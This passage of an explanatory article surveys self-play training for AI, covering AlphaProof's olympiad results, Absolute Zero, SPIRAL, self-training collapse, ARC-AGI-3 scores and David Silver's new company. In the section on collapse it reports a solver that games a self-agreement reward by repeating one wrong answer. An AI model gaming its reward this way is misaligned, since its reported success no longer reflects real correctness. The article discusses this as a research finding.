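For a very hard problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variations, such as simpler cases, and a copy of AlphaProof trains on them before trying the original again. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and from the undergraduate Putnam competition.

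| Computing time per problem, on one chip | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, including practice on variations | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, including practice on variations | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), that was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arranging things.

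AlphaProof had far more time than the contestants, and it had help. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof trained for two to three days on each problem it solved. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong ones.

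### What AlphaProof took from people

DeepMind gave AlphaProof far more human material than it had given AlphaZero.

| Stage | Human material |
|---|---|
| Initial training | About 300 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of code and mathematical text |
| Imitation | About 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs that people wrote |
| Choice of problems | About 1 million problems in ordinary language, which a language model translated into 80 million Lean statements |
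| Learning from its own proofs | Mathlib's theorems as tools, and Mathlib's proof steps as a tenth of the training examples |

AlphaProof still learned a great deal from its own attempts. It started this last stage trained to imitate human proofs, and as the stage went on it solved more and more problems that it had not trained on. By the end, it solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

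To measure how much the human material contributed, someone would have to train the same prover from random parameters. It would probably have trouble starting to learn, because a network that writes random text almost never produces a valid tactic and so would have almost no successes to learn from. Chess avoids this problem because even a random player chooses among legal moves, and every game ends with a result.

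AlphaProof is also still narrow. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians invent new ones.

### A model that sets its own problems

Language models can generate their own problems as well as solve them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to do both. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the correct output. As the solver, it has to work out a missing part. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the list 1, 2, 3 gives 12. The model can turn this into three kinds of puzzle:

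- **Deduction:** given the program and the list, predict 12.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 12, find a list that produces it. A list containing only the number 6 would count.
- **Induction:** given a description and some examples of inputs and outputs, write the program. The computer checks it on other examples.

The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, $\bar r$:

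$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model gets a reward of 0.875 for setting a puzzle that it solves in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves in seven of eight. It gets nothing for puzzles it always or never solves. It therefore does best by setting puzzles it can only just solve, and these have to get harder as it improves. This gives it the benefit of an opponent that improves at the same rate.

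Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program, which returned its input unchanged. Their main test used a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model specialised in code. Its average score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding tests, although it had practised only on code puzzles it had created. Overall, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size that had practised on problems people selected.

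The training method was the same for every model, so the differences in improvement probably came largely from the starting model. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, and its mathematics average rose from 3.4% to 6.8%.

### From three-card poker to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play in the strict sense, with one language model playing both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and its reward depended only on who won.

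Kuhn poker rewards a simple kind of calculation. Each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, queen or king. Suppose you hold the queen and your opponent bets another chip. If you fold, you lose 1 chip. If you call, you win 2 against the jack and lose 2 against the king. Let $q$ be the probability that your opponent is bluffing with the jack. Calling is then worth, on average,

$$2q - 2(1-q) = 4q-2$$

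This is better than losing 1 chip if $q$ is above a quarter.

After 400 training steps, the average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A version that played only Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, achieved most of that gain, reaching 43.4%.

The opponent mattered too. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model did. The self-play model won only slightly more than half its games against recent versions of itself. This supports the idea that a model learns more from an opponent that keeps improving than from one that stays the same.

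Training also had to allow for unequal roles, because the first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage. If the first player averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a draw is below average for the first and above average for the second. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the average for that role. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its test average fell from 44% to 40%.

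Liu and colleagues think the games taught the model habits that also help in mathematics. They used another language model to label the reasoning and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games late in training and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculations of average payoff appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. A habit that appears in both may have come from the games, but the model could also have had it before playing them.

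### What the models already knew

The models in Absolute Zero and SPIRAL had been trained on an enormous amount of human text before self-play began, so neither paper shows what self-play can do alone. "Zero data" describes only the self-play stage. The models' improvement could be new ability, or better use of ability they had picked up from text.

Some of SPIRAL's results point to the second explanation. Before training, the Qwen model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against a Gemini model, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. Yet the Qwen model could already solve 73% of a standard set of mathematics problems. It surely contained more information about noughts and crosses than a random player, so it probably failed to turn that information into usable moves. Practice could fix that without improving its reasoning much.

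The gains were also much smaller for models that had already had further training.

| Model | Earlier training | Average before SPIRAL | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Base model | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Base model | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker, 8 billion | Base model | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Also trained to follow instructions | 23.9% | 25.9% |
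| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 7 billion | Also trained to reason | 60.4% | 61.8% |

Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model to copy 25,000 games played by a larger one, without self-play. It scored 39.7%, a gain slightly over half as large as SPIRAL's. Self-play added something beyond copying, but much of the benefit came simply from practising this sort of task.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also asks whether Absolute Zero's training takes a model beyond what it could already do. If a model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts before this training, it has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, its score on a single attempt improves greatly, even though it could already find the solution. Zhao and colleagues scored one answer per problem, so their results don't show whether training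 added new abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

Like AlphaProof, these models probably couldn't have started from random parameters, because nearly everything they wrote would have been nonsense. But a baby can learn from the effects of its first movements, and a chess program can learn from the effects of random moves. Whether a learner can do without human data therefore depends partly on whether its environment gives a beginner useful feedback.

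*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) addresses pretraining, the stage at which language models normally learn from human text. If self-play at that stage produced broad abilities, they would be much better evidence than the gains of Absolute Zero or SPIRAL.

### When self-made problems go wrong

Models that train on problems they generate themselves can also get worse. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that such collapses are common and still poorly understood. It distinguishes two safeguards, a filter that controls which problems enter training and the reward for answering them.

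A solver rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers can score perfectly by giving the same wrong answer every time. It learns to agree with itself faster when the proposer has access to the correct answers, because the proposer then supplies cleaner problems. *Survive or Collapse* concludes that the filter matters more than fine-tuning the reward. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the normal outcome when either safeguard fails.

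Board games have both safeguards, since every legal game is a valid problem and the rules determine the result. Lean provides both for proofs. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model sets itself optimisation problems, and standard solver software provides the check. Essays and conversations have no such checker. Another language model can act as judge, but according to the survey, the reward is then only as good as the judge. Etzioni's objection about unclear objectives still applies in these cases.

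Improvement can also level off early. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) tested one method for six rounds and found little gain after the third. That method amounts to imitating examples, so we should expect it to stop near the level of those examples. *SPADE* mentions a plateau in R-Zero, a system in which one model sets problems for another. A later system got past the plateau by using more human material, basing its problems on a store of knowledge from pretraining. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, kept improving for 40 days using only its own games.

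Another remedy is to supply more games. *GameSmith* (2026) proposes scaling up self-play with synthetic games, much as XLand generated new games for its agents.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how well a system handles games it has never seen. It follows Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and humans can solve all of the games.

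The best AI score at the release was about 0.5%. In July 2026, ARC Prize gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30.16%. In September, it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on its standard set-up, the same for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9% on another set-up, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between models. The higher figure is also informative because it came from the same model on the same day. A network's range depends partly on the system around it, just as KataGo's strength depends on its search. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

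Astra's scores are strong evidence that machines can master games they haven't practised. They are weak evidence about self-play, because Astra learned largely from human text. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning, so trial and error may account for some of Astra's performance, but the scores don't show how much.

The result fits the cultural hypothesis about human evolution quite well. Human text contains what many generations learned about objects, goals, tricks and games, and this inherited knowledge may explain how both people and Astra quickly make sense of unfamiliar games. But DeepMind's AdA learned to adapt to new games in XLand without studying human text, so such knowledge isn't always necessary. Testing an agent trained like AdA on ARC-AGI-3 would give a better idea of how well an agent can do with experience alone.

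### The bet on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero and co-wrote "Reward is enough", expects AI to get much further by learning from experience than from human text. He and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued for this in "Era of Experience" in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they want agents to learn continuously over months or years instead of being trained once. The agents would also predict the results of their actions with internal simulations called world models. MuZero's model of each game is an early, narrow example.

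Silver and Sutton expect agents' experience to far outgrow the supply of human data. That is plausible, since people write a limited amount and an agent can keep acting. But more experience helps only if the agent can tell success from failure, which is often the hard part outside games, code and formal proofs. AlphaProof is the closest thing to a large test of the idea in mathematics, and it started from human text.

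Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. He says it aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that he was seeking about a billion dollars, which would be the largest first funding round for any European start-up. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put the company's value at $5 billion in September and reported that it had recruited several DeepMind veterans.

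If Ineffable Intelligence trained a broadly capable system without human text, that result would remove the main uncertainty in the language-model experiments. The company doesn't appear to have published any research results.
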